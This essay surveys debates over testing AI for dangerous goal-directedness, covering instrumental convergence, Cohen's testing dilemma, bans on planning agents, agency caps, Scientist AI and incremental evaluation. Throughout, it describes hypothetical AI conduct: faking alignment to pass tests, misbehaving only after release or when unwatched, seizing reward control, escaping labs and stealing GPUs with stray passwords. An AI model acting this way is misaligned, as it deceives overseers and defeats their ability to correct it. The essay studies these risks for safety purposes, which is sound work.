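# Testing for Dangerous Levels of Goal-Directedness in AI

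## What goal-directedness is and what a test for a dangerous level would look for

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome, persisting and changing its plans when something gets in the way. People have a good deal of it. A growing number of AI systems do too, because customers want software that finishes a job instead of stopping at the first error. Some AI safety researchers, who study how AI could do serious harm, fear that a system with enough goal-directedness and enough ability could cause a catastrophe, up to the permanent loss of human control over the future. Nobody knows how much would be enough. Developers could test stronger and stronger systems until one does something dangerous, but such a test might itself cause the harm, and a dangerous system might pass it.

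Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen illustrate goal-directedness with baking a cake in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Someone given exact instructions can bake a cake by following the steps, but someone told only to produce a cake has to work out the steps themselves. If the oven breaks, the instructions don't cover what to do next, but a person who is trying to get a cake will ask a neighbour for help.

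The 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* draws the same contrast in software. Two programs play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One searches ahead through the possible replies and picks the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table of stored answers. Nobody could tell them apart in ordinary play. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Good performance on familiar tasks is therefore poor evidence of goal-directedness. A better test is whether an observer can predict what a system will do in a new situation by working out which action would best serve the goal.

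Rules can shape behaviour without being goals in this sense. Barnett and Gillen separate outcomes from constraints with a little information theory. Let *a* stand for a system's early actions, *s* for the relevant state of the world some time later, and *g* for whether the system met its goal. A goal about outcomes satisfies

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

where MI is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells an observer about another, and ε is a small number. Once the observer knows how things turned out, in other words, learning what the system did adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. With a constraint such as "never lie" the dependence runs the other way: the actions settle the matter and the eventual result adds almost nothing. Most real tasks mix the two, as chess combines checkmate with a list of legal moves. The case that worries Barnett and Gillen is a capable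 system that has picked up the wrong outcome and lacks the constraints its makers meant it to have.

Capability is what a system can do if it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do when given the chance. Goal-directedness concerns how a system uses its capabilities, so it shows in propensities, but a tester can mistake a lack of capability for a lack of goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out this problem in tests that compare an agent's actions with the best possible ones, where an agent that keeps failing may have no goal or may be bad at the task.

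Goal-directedness is also separate from the content of the goal, since a system can pursue a cancer cure or a fraud with the same tenacity. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from the ones its makers intended. Most of the fears in this dispute concern systems that are misaligned, capable and strongly goal-directed.

### One goal everywhere, or whatever goal the context supplies

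In an exchange with Gillen that became the online dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Matt MacDermott drew a useful distinction between two kinds of goal-directedness. A system might have one fixed goal that it works towards in every context, or it might be able to work capably towards goals, with the context determining which goal it pursues, if any. MacDermott thinks that high capability implies the second kind but not the first, and that a fixed goal is far more obviously dangerous.

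A system with a fixed goal has the same reason to protect its plans whether it is writing code, answering a safety questionnaire or talking to the engineer who can switch it off. If a system instead takes its goal from the context, it has no reason to care how the next conversation turns out. MacDermott gives the example of an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project, which requires it to set objectives, break them into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. It might also know how to break into a server and take over extra GPUs, the chips used for such research, and yet "not see any reason to".

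Gillen doubts that this milder sort of system would stay mild. Research consists largely of noticing that something is missing and going to get it, and an AI good enough to make new discoveries must have learned to do this across thousands of varied situations. Gillen thinks any truly novel six-month project would contain more than ten parts that depart further from the training data than the GPU theft does, and sees no reason why a system that can manage those would stop short of the theft. Gillen also thinks that goals tied to a context are unstable. For example, an agent trained to prefer one style of research might notice after six months of work that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and start correcting that habit because it gets in the way.

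MacDermott could not refute the point about novelty but did not accept the conclusion. MacDermott thinks a system can learn to combine human-like habits very effectively without ever searching everything it knows for ways to achieve its goal. On this view, there need not be "a single dial of consequentialism", where consequentialism means choosing actions for their results. A system could look many moves ahead in chess but merely repeat jokes it has come across, without considering their effect.

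The two of them left the question open. It matters a lot for testing, because a dangerous level is a simple idea only if goal-directedness is a single quantity. If MacDermott is right, a low score on one kind of task is little evidence of a low score on another. His distinction also becomes less reassuring as tasks get longer, because a goal confined to one context can still last six months.

### Why a harmless goal might lead to dangerous means

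Instrumental convergence is the usual argument that a system with a harmless-seeming goal could be dangerous. It is the claim that many different goals give reasons to pursue the same few means, chiefly gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A robot fetching coffee, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. Barnett and Gillen add that people want the same resources and can fight back, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have strong reasons to disempower people. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* treats power-seeking as a consequence of goal-directedness, not as part of its definition. Testers should do the same, because defining goal-directedness as power-seeking would assume that one leads to the other instead of testing it.

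In June 2026 a philosophical paper disputed the step from this idea to catastrophe. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls apart three claims that tend to travel together:

- Certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

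Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for AI catastrophe depends on the last claim on the list, and Thorstad finds that the leading defences of that claim do not establish it.

One of those defences is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. In one example, the agent can enter a room on the left or a room on the right, each with several states to move between, or a single shutdown state that it can never leave. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of those rewards favour the right-hand room as favour shutdown. In that sense, "most" goals favour staying on.

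Thorstad replies that we can learn little about the agent we have from the swapped versions. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing in either room above 2 will shut down. Other agents with the same numbers in other places would not, but that helps predict what this agent will do only if its training could easily have given it those values instead. Thorstad also applies the theorem to a layout where the single shutdown state is replaced by a large closed network of harmless states, a "Dreamland" in which the agent counts sheep. By the same counting, most agents should now enter Dreamland and never leave. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting options is not much of a guide to behaviour.

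These are good objections to any argument that runs from goal-directedness alone to disaster. They leave open how a particular trained system will behave, and Thorstad's own evidence on that question is thin. Told to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, the language model GPT-4o refused, on moral grounds, to infect everyone with tumours. That answer demonstrates moral understanding, which is a capability, but it is weak evidence of propensity, meaning what a model does forty steps into a long task when a restriction keeps it from the result. Testers can therefore use instrumental convergence to decide which behaviours to watch for, but not to predict how far a model will take them.

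### Whether useful work already needs a dangerous amount

The danger threshold is the supposed level of goal-directedness above which a system with given abilities and access could cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Gillen argue that some of the things people want AI for would require goal-directedness close to or above this level.

Barnett and Gillen start from "hard tasks", meaning work on the scale of curing cancer, the Manhattan Project or proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody can write down the steps beforehand, so users have to specify the task by its outcome. The obstacles are new and varied, and preparing a response to each in advance would take a huge amount of computation. A system needs less computation, and generalises better, if it keeps aiming for the outcome and works out how to deal with each obstacle as it comes up. But a system that has got past a hundred obstacles can probably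 get past another roughly similar one, and human oversight may be such an obstacle. Barnett and Gillen expect escape from a well-guarded laboratory to be "incredibly difficult", but are not sure that it would be much harder than the research itself.

Finally, Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI's goal is likely to differ from the one its developers intended, because developers today train it by rewarding its outward behaviour, and many different inner goals fit the same behaviour. They conclude that the goal-directedness and capability required for hard tasks are enough to cause a catastrophe if the AI is misaligned, even if it is not superintelligent and pursues its goal imperfectly. They treat goal-directedness as a spectrum and do not quantify the dangerous level. If they are right, though, a test that gradually raises goal-directedness has no comfortable margin between useful and dangerous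 levels in which to stop.

In 2026, AI systems, some of them guided by mathematicians, proved theorems comparable in standing to Fermat's Last Theorem, and no catastrophe followed. I think this is weak evidence against the broadest reading of the argument.

Barnett and Gillen describe theorem-proving as one of the few kinds of research in which people can check the final answer and use that check to train a system. There is no such check for choosing what to research or designing a method for a vaguely stated problem.

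The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different doubt in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. The report distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which a mind represents its goal separately from the process that pursues it, from a "messy" kind, which emerges from a mix of local habits, impulses and rules of thumb. Talk of an AI's goals suggests the clean kind, but much human behaviour is messy. Someone may not think of cookies until they pass the jar, and then reach in without deciding to. A bond trader with well-honed instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but then do badly in cryptocurrency, where those instincts are wrong.

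A messy AI could still be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that people are messy and still seek power, and Gillen expects the first dangerous AIs to be as messy as anything in biology. A better reason to doubt that useful AIs must be dangerous is that doing a task may require much less goal-directedness than plotting to gain power. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly in order to win, but it would have to be far more goal-directed to play well only as a step in a long plan to gain power. Carlsmith suggests that the same gap might hold for more advanced work, including science. If so, an AI could be goal-directed enough to be useful without being goal-directed enough to be dangerous.

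Current agents give this view some support. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, an August 2026 survey, reports that agents still have trouble keeping to long-term goals, and that distractions and accumulated errors divert them. But surveys lag behind the newest systems, and developers are working hard to fix this weakness.

### What an escalating test would vary and record

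An escalating test is a series of tests on ever stronger or less restricted systems, meant to find where dangerous behaviour begins. Take MacDermott's research project. Testers might start with a weak model, a task of an hour, a sealed computer and ample GPUs. They could then make the GPUs run short, and leave a password to someone else's server where the model will come across it. From there they can turn up several things:

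- the strength of the model;
- its reasoning effort, meaning how much computation it spends thinking before it acts;
- the length of the task, from an hour to weeks;
- its access to tools, money, passwords and the internet;
- the safeguards, such as monitoring software or a person who must approve each risky step, which testers would loosen one by one.

Changing one of these settings at a time lets testers see which change caused the behaviour. It also requires many runs, and the settings interact, so a stronger model may do nothing alarming until it also has a longer task. Access is the hardest setting to hold fixed, and in several tests in 2026 models got into real outside systems.

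A test would begin by measuring ordinary competence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a sensible order for the tests. The researchers first gave the agent standard capability tests, so that they would not mistake a lack of ability for a lack of goal-directedness. They then altered the environment and set tasks with several goals, to see whether the agent kept pursuing its goal. Finally, they used probes, which are simple tools for reading a network's internal activity, to check whether that activity contained information about the goal.

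Persistence needs a scale of some kind. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari, who grade whether a system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. At level 0 for purpose a system merely reacts; at level 1 it can restate its goal but is easy to redirect. For persistence, level 0 means giving up at once and level 1 means lasting two or three steps. Chiappetta and Mahari intend the resulting levels to serve as thresholds for managing risk. A high grade need not be alarming, since a good assistant also resists distraction. (Whether any such scale, or the more formal measures that researchers have proposed, really captures goal-directedness is a question for a later section.)

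The alarming behaviours are in how the model pursues its goal, such as using the stray password, working around a restriction, hiding what it had done, or carrying on after an instruction to stop. Testers would need to record how often each happened over many runs, because one clean run proves little about a model's tendencies. They would also need to record any signs that the model knew it was being tested.

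Researchers disagree about whether anyone should complete the series. Some think nobody can safely test strongly goal-directed AI, so developers should not build it. Others want testing to continue in small steps, with developers stopping or adding protections well short of the level they think is dangerous. A third group would require developers to make an evidence-backed argument that each test is safe enough before running it.

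## The view that strongly goal-directed AI cannot be tested safely and should not be built

In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed in *Science* that developers be stopped from building one kind of AI, long-term planning agents (LTPAs), which plan over long periods towards a goal more effectively than people do. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, quotes the main recommendation: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs".

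Cohen and his co-authors want to ban capable planning agents because they think no test could show such an agent to be safe, whereas regulators usually ban a product after tests have found it dangerous.

### Why a test would be either dangerous or uninformative

The argument starts with what a capable planning agent has reason to do. Cohen set this out on the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024, using the example of an agent that learns by reinforcement: it receives a numerical reward for good results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. Cohen assumes four things about it:

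- It forms and checks hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It gathers information whenever the information is worth the cost.
- It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward would pay.
- It can experiment with such interference fairly cheaply.

An agent like this would probably discover that it could get more reward by controlling the reward directly than by earning it. Once it had control, the main threat to its reward would be people taking control back, so it would have reason to prevent them. It could never bring that risk to zero, so it would always have reason to do a little more to reduce it. Cohen's argument also requires that the agent have some course of action it can expect to succeed. An agent that is too weak or too well confined would gain nothing by trying to take control.

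That condition makes testing awkward. Suppose developers have built a capable planning agent and want to know whether it would escape if it could. They might give it a working route to the outside world. If the agent is dangerous, it will escape, and the test will have caused the disaster that the developers were testing for.

The developers might instead stage a false opportunity to escape, on a sealed computer made to look like the real world. The test works if the agent is fooled, because it then tries to escape, without effect, and the developers shut it down. But an agent that recognises the test will also realise that the developers will release it only if it passes. In Cohen's words, it concludes, "I'd better pretend to be aligned". A safe agent would behave just as well, so the developers learn very little from good behaviour.

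Cohen accepts that tricks of this kind work on weaker systems and expects them to go on working for some time. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years in which the trick succeeded on the best agents available, and the whole record would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised the test. (Some models already recognise some tests, and a later section looks at those experiments.)

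An agent may not even need to recognise a test to pass it. Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research, who makes the same case in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), points out that an agent could behave well until a fixed date, by which time its developers will have released it. It could also behave well nearly always and misbehave only when its supervisors are not paying attention. Making the test environment more realistic would not expose either strategy.

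The dilemma arises only if an agent has a goal that reaches beyond the test, because otherwise it gains nothing from passing. If MacDermott is right that a capable system can take its goal from each context, such a system has no reason to fake good behavior now to gain freedom later. This helps testers only a little, because they don't know in advance which kind of system they have. The dilemma also applies only to tests that observe what a system does. Someone who could read an agent's plans from its internal activity would not need to offer it any opportunity, but nobody can yet do this reliably enough to rely on it heavily.

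### How much a pass is worth

An example shows how uninformative a test can be. Suppose that 10% of the systems that reach a test are dangerous, that 90% of the dangerous systems pass, and that every safe system passes. Out of 1,000 systems, 90 dangerous ones and 900 safe ones pass, so 9.1% of the systems that pass are dangerous. The test has lowered the risk only from 10% to 9.1%, which hardly justifies running it.

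If dangerous systems pass only 10% of the time, 10 of them get through, and 10 out of 910 is 1.1%. In general, with *p* for the share of systems that are dangerous and *q* for the share of dangerous systems that pass,

P(dangerous | pass) = *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, the risk that remains after a pass depends on *q* as follows.

| Dangerous systems that pass | Risk remaining after a pass |
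|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

A failure is far more informative than a pass here, because only dangerous systems fail. But developers release systems on the strength of passes.

A ninefold reduction in risk, from 10% to 1.1%, is less impressive if the remaining 1.1% is a chance of permanently losing control of the future. To reduce the risk from 10% to one in a million, dangerous systems would have to pass the test no more than about once in 110,000 attempts.

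Repeating the test helps only if each attempt gives a dangerous system a new chance to fail. If it has an independent 90% chance of passing each time, ten passes in a row lower the risk to 3.7%. If instead nine in ten dangerous systems can recognise every version of the test and the rest can recognise none, ten passes leave the risk at 9.1%, the same as after one pass.

Testers also have to estimate *q*, and can do so only from systems they already know to be dangerous, which will usually be weaker ones. Cohen's claim about tricks effectively means that *q* might jump from a low value to a high one at some level of ability, without warning in the earlier results. Testers who measured 10% on last year's systems and assumed the same for this year's would put the remaining risk at 1.1% when it was really 9.1%.

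The 10% starting figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one. Opponents of testing can make their case even if it is low, as long as *q* could be close to 1 for the systems that matter most.

### The attempt that nobody can rehearse

Engineers normally learn from failure. Aircraft became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the next design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that people cannot use this method for AI capable of killing everyone. He wrote that they have to get such a system right on the "first critical try", because if they fail nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

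In attempts before the critical one, the AI could not have succeeded in taking over, so a system that was waiting for its chance and a system with no wish for power would both have behaved well. Their behavior would differ only on the critical try. The dilemma concerns what testers can learn from one test, and Yudkowsky's argument extends it to any series of tests, however long, even if the AI behaves well in all of them.

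In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith examines the idea of a first critical try, which he ties to the first moment, if there is one, at which AIs could disempower humanity if they tried. A single AI might be able to do this alone, several might do it by coordinating, or many might do it by seeking power at around the same time without coordinating. These cases call for different precautions. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly avoid some of them entirely, for instance by never letting one AI become powerful enough to take over without help.

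So a first critical try is not inevitable, and the argument allows that developers can learn from rehearsals. Failures short of catastrophe can reveal how training produces bad goals and which safeguards break first. But developers cannot observe the critical case directly in these rehearsals, so they would have to infer what would happen from cases that were different. How far that inference can be trusted is one of the main disputes between this camp and those who favour testing in small steps.

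Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David say that developers cannot work out beforehand where the danger begins. Their paper, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025), builds on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In a well-known example, an AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

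Write *M* for the score that training pushes up, *G* for how well the model does what its developers really want, and ξ for the gap between them:

ξ = *M* − *G*

Maier and colleagues ask what happens to *G* when training selects models with ever higher scores *M*. They draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which suggest that the answer depends mainly on whether *G* or the gap ξ takes extreme values more often. If *G* does, raising the score keeps producing better models. If ξ does, the highest-scoring models are increasingly those with the largest gaps, and further training becomes useless or, in the worst case, lowers *G* as *M* rises.

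To find out which case they are in, developers would need to know how ξ behaves at the extremes. That would require a mathematical statement of *G*, meaning everything they want from the system, and nobody can write one. Maier and colleagues conclude that the breaking point "cannot be located ex ante" (beforehand). They add that agents under heavy optimisation would tend to resist correction, so developers might not be able to recover after passing the breaking point.

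This argument is narrower than it looks, because the theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions and the authors offer the harmful case only as a plausible default. People can sometimes notice a point approaching even if they can't calculate it in advance. Anyone watching the boat go in circles can see that something is wrong without a formula for good racing. The fear that people would notice too late depends on the claims about resistance and concealment, which need their own evidence.

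Maier and colleagues want developers to stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or to limit the model's size so that it cannot be pushed too far. This remedy also conflicts with their own conclusion, because if nobody knows where the breaking point is, developers cannot tell whether a given margin is wide enough.

### A ban on capable planning agents

Cohen wants lawmakers to legally define long-term planning agents and ban the development of those above a certain level of capability. An algorithm meets the definition if its makers designed it to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen's proposal, published in *Science*, also includes strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, in practice mostly advanced chips.

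The definition covers some harmless systems. Cohen says that planning agents could in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make or recognise one, and that lawmakers should relax the ban as that knowledge improves. Until then the ban would stop some useful work, which Cohen accepts because the alternative is to wait for a catastrophe to show which systems are dangerous.

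Regulators cannot find the ban's threshold by testing finished agents, because the ban is meant to prevent such agents from being built. Cohen therefore suggests listing the abilities an AI would need to escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimating what resources and training would produce them. Osogami quotes the corresponding rule from *Science*, under which a system counts as "dangerously capable" if developers trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". The word "potentially" means that regulators would only have to show that they could not rule out a system's escape.

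The only specific measure proposed is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to count, but nobody knows where to set the threshold. On the podcast, Cohen first suggested that models trained with fewer than "10 to the 20 something" operations might be safe to exempt, then said it might be "10 to the 30 something". The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, but no ban, on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations. Osogami estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵, so a ban at the EU threshold would already have covered a widely used language model.

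Training compute also doesn't capture everything that makes an agent capable, because a model can gain a great deal after training by thinking longer or searching through many plans. Osogami considers limiting this later computation too, but finds it hard to make such a limit work. Several people can run copies of the same agent at once, stored results from one run can feed into another, and an agent that keeps learning can come to produce quickly what once took a long search. Such an agent could become a better planner without crossing any limit on its original training.

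Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people. A model imitating someone writing an essay might do extraordinary internal calculations, but its essay would be only about as effective as the person's. A later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), gives reasons to be less reassured by this. A language model learns from almost everyone's writing rather than one person's, and it can use tools and run as many copies in parallel. It can also pick up human goals, such as self-preservation, from the text it imitates.

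The practical objection to a ban is that many people want these agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the pressures to build them. Companies compete to sell the most capable systems, governments want military advantages, and Russell has estimated the present value of human-level AI at around 10 quadrillion dollars. Competition favours more autonomous systems because they can do more. A company or country that obeyed a ban would lose these benefits to rivals that did not.

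The authors see global coordination as the only way out of this contest. Cohen would like governments to sign treaties with compliance checks and to deny hardware to countries that won't take part. Inspectors could count chips, but they would also have to learn what the chips were training, since a harmless model and a banned agent might need the same chips. Cohen concedes that a law strong enough to solve the problem might not be politically possible yet, and suggests export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests in the meantime.

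None of this refutes the case for a ban, because a rule can be right and still be hard to enforce. Its proponents could fairly answer that the alternative is to let competition determine how dangerous AI becomes. But a ban that is enforced in only some countries would move the most dangerous work to wherever oversight is weakest, and would then reduce the danger only if the countries outside it were well behind in AI development.

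### Caps on agency and on unsupervised action

Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph would allow agents but limit how agentic they can be. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), they treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three parts. Preference rigidity is how firmly a system keeps to the same preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it can get without asking a person for guidance, and goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first approach fails.

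They propose to measure and adjust each part from inside the model. Researchers would train a probe to recognise the pattern of internal activity that goes with, say, high persistence. They could then shift the model's activity in that direction or away from it:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the internal activity at some layer of the network, *v* is the direction that corresponds to more persistence, and α sets how far to push the activity in that direction. Setting α to 1 would move a second probe's reading by one standard deviation. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". An agent that helps run a power grid might have its persistence slider turned up for reliability and the other two sliders turned down.

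Regulators could use the readings to set different limits for different industries, and insurers could use them to set premiums. For the most serious risks, developers would have to stop if the readings exceeded a hard ceiling. One advantage of the scheme is that a model's internal activity might be harder to disguise than its behaviour.

Boddy and Joseph don't say where the ceiling should be. They expect policymakers to set limits by learning at what degree of agency misalignment occurs. The obvious way to learn this is to raise agency until something goes wrong, which is the escalating test that a ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary. The sliders are also a hypothesis, and Boddy and Joseph say the approach still needs testing across different agents and uses. A cap on agency would be unreliable if agency were measured poorly.

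Osogami proposes counting actions, which are easier to observe. Developers would first remove any action that is plainly dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. But a long series of individually harmless steps can still lead to a terrible outcome, so regulators would limit how many steps an agent may take before a person has to intervene. They would allow sequences of length *T* only when there was enough evidence that all sequences of length *T* − 1 carried a very low risk.

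A developer applying for permission would describe the actions its agent can take, state the limit on steps and how it counts them, and supply evidence that shorter sequences are safe. If an agent may take 100 steps alone and a research project needs 10,000, a supervisor would have to step in about 100 times. Osogami intends this to slow the growth of autonomy.

The threshold is based on experience, which makes it less arbitrary than a figure for training compute but also means that it rises whenever experience is good. Somebody has to run agents for *T* steps to learn whether *T* + 1 is acceptable, so Osogami's proposal ends up close to testing in small steps, although it starts from the dilemma. It also has the same problem with patient agents. An agent that is waiting for a date, or for the first sequence long enough to be worth exploiting, would be expected to have a perfect record at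 *T* − 1 steps.

Enforcement also has gaps. Developers would choose what counts as an action, and a single command can start a program that runs for days. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own steps and shut down at the limit, but this relies on the agent to enforce its own restriction. He admits he has no solution for separate agents that work together by chance, and would leave deliberate evasion to legal penalties. Such a limit seems most useful for ordinary agents whose errors build up over time, and least useful for the deceptive agent that motivated it.

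### Building predictors instead of agents

Bengio's alternative is to build highly capable AI that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning what a system can do in the world. It claims that loss of control requires all three, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger. The proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence, is designed to have no goal-directedness, and can only answer questions with probabilities.

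The design has two parts. The first proposes theories that might explain the data, and the second uses those theories to work out how likely an answer is. The second part averages over all the plausible theories, giving more weight to simple ones and to those that fit the data well. If two equally good theories disagree about whether a drug is poisonous, the system should report substantial uncertainty rather than arbitrarily pick one.

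Bengio and colleagues hope people could use such a system to speed up research, check the actions of other AIs and help build smarter systems safely. They also offer it as an answer to the demand for agents. Governments might find it easier to agree on restrictions if a safer kind of AI already offered many of the benefits.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument for why a predictor would not develop goals. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, which is full of people pursuing their own ends. The new design would first relabel the text, so that "the drug is safe" becomes "this company said that the drug is safe". The predictor must then estimate separately whether the drug is safe. This way, it can learn that people lie and scheme without learning to do either.

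Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may score the predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, but never on what happens after someone uses its predictions. They also cannot choose between two versions of the predictor by comparing what happens when each is used. A predictor trained this way can forecast the effects of its own answers, but training has never rewarded it for causing them.

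The paper turns this into a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group before training begins to favour some over others, and let *C* be the most that training could multiply that fraction. Then

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

As an illustration, if at most one in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that by at most 1,000, the chance would be no more than one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny because causing a catastrophe would take many errors in the same direction, with the predictor repeatedly understating the danger. They argue that *C* should be modest because nothing in training rewards that pattern. They have not measured either number for a real system.

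Scientist AI also has a threshold, but for risk rather than goal-directedness. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with saying nothing. If the increase in the logarithm of the odds exceeds a limit α, the system withholds the answer. Suppose the odds of harm are 1 to 10,000 if the system says nothing and 3 to 10,000 if it answers. The increase is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, so a limit of 0.7 would block the answer. People choose the limit according to how much risk they will accept. This avoids the need to find the point at which goal-directedness becomes dangerous, but it depends on the predictor estimating harm accurately.

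The authors acknowledge that their bound does not cover deliberate misuse, several predictors interacting, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They specify what the relabelling of text must achieve but do not provide a method. They also can't fully exclude a hidden process inside the network that steers important answers while producing plausible explanations. Such a process would have to leave traces in those explanations or sustain the rare pattern of errors, so it is unlikely if their assumptions hold.

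The hardest objection is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds back the result. The paper proposes having the Scientist AI check such requests and refuse the dangerous ones, and it also calls for laws and treaties. The 2026 guarantees cover only the predictor, not an agent that someone builds around it.

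Some critics go further and doubt that the line between predicting and acting is clear. An AI that grades chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes part of a chess player once someone always plays the move it grades highest. The critics are right that the finished system can be an agent even if neither part is one alone. An honest predictor still differs from an agent in an important way, because it gives the same probability whatever people intend to do with it. An agent chooses its outputs to bring about a result, so it has reason to change them to get around any safeguard people add.

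For the same reason, an honest predictor would gain nothing from passing a test and would have no reason to behave differently during one, so the dilemma would not apply to it. But developers would need to know that their predictor really was disinterested, and a capable agent posing as one would also give reassuring answers. The case for trusting it would therefore have to rest largely on how they trained it. If a customer then wrapped the predictor in a program that pursued a goal for months, the combined system would be a long-term planning agent, with the same reasons to escape and to hide its motives.

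## The view that testing should go on in small steps

Many AI developers accept that a test can mislead but still want to keep testing. They would make systems stronger a little at a time and measure each one before building the next. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's version of this plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues think developers could plausibly build powerful systems by 2030.

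### Why measure at all

Companies and governments have strong reasons to build capable agents, and a developer who refuses to test one does not stop a rival from selling one. If nobody studies such an agent's behavior in a laboratory, customers will discover it after giving the agent access to their computers and passwords. A ban would prevent this only if it held everywhere.

Theory has also settled little so far. Gillen and MacDermott could not agree on whether an AI capable of six months of research would also steal GPUs. An experiment could at least show whether one particular agent does. Supporters of measurement add that theory has often been wrong about AI, although the evidence for this is clearer for AI's capabilities than for its behavior. In January 2026 a researcher who now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, forecast how good AI would be at software engineering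 by the end of the year. A month later the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". This suggests that a safety plan built on prediction can go out of date within weeks, though it doesn't refute Cohen's argument, which concerns agents that may not exist yet.

The best reason to test now is that failures do the least harm while systems are weak. If a weak agent misuses a password, its developers can switch it off, look for the cause in its training and check whether their fix works on the next version. If they first find the same flaw in a much stronger agent, that agent may do more damage and may also be able to hide. Even someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try should want to find as many failures as possible before then.

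Cohen's dilemma involves an agent that recognises every test and fakes good behaviour perfectly. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) says that agents that are bad at deceiving people will plausibly appear before agents that are good at it. If so, testers will be able to catch deceptive agents for a time, and developers who refuse to test will miss that chance.

This approach depends on the steps being small. Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump sharply as long as developers increase inputs such as computing power and research effort fairly gradually. They make no assumption about dates. If AI speeds up AI research, developers might take ten small steps in a month, and the method could still work if someone tested at each step. But Shah and colleagues think that a single step from a chatbot to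 a system that could replace all human economic work would very likely bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen. Behaviour might also change abruptly while capability grows smoothly, as Cohen expects when an agent first recognises a test.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that would enable severe harm. Shah and colleagues describe these evaluations mainly as a defence against people who misuse AI, and expect to run similar ones for AI that acts against its developers.

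Suppose the developers fear that an agent could copy itself to a server they do not control. They would begin with a threat model, an account of how the harm could happen and what abilities it would require. The agent might have to find a weakness in the network, get a login, pay for computing time and avoid detection. The developers would then choose a capability threshold, the level at which these abilities would make severe harm much easier than it is with existing tools.

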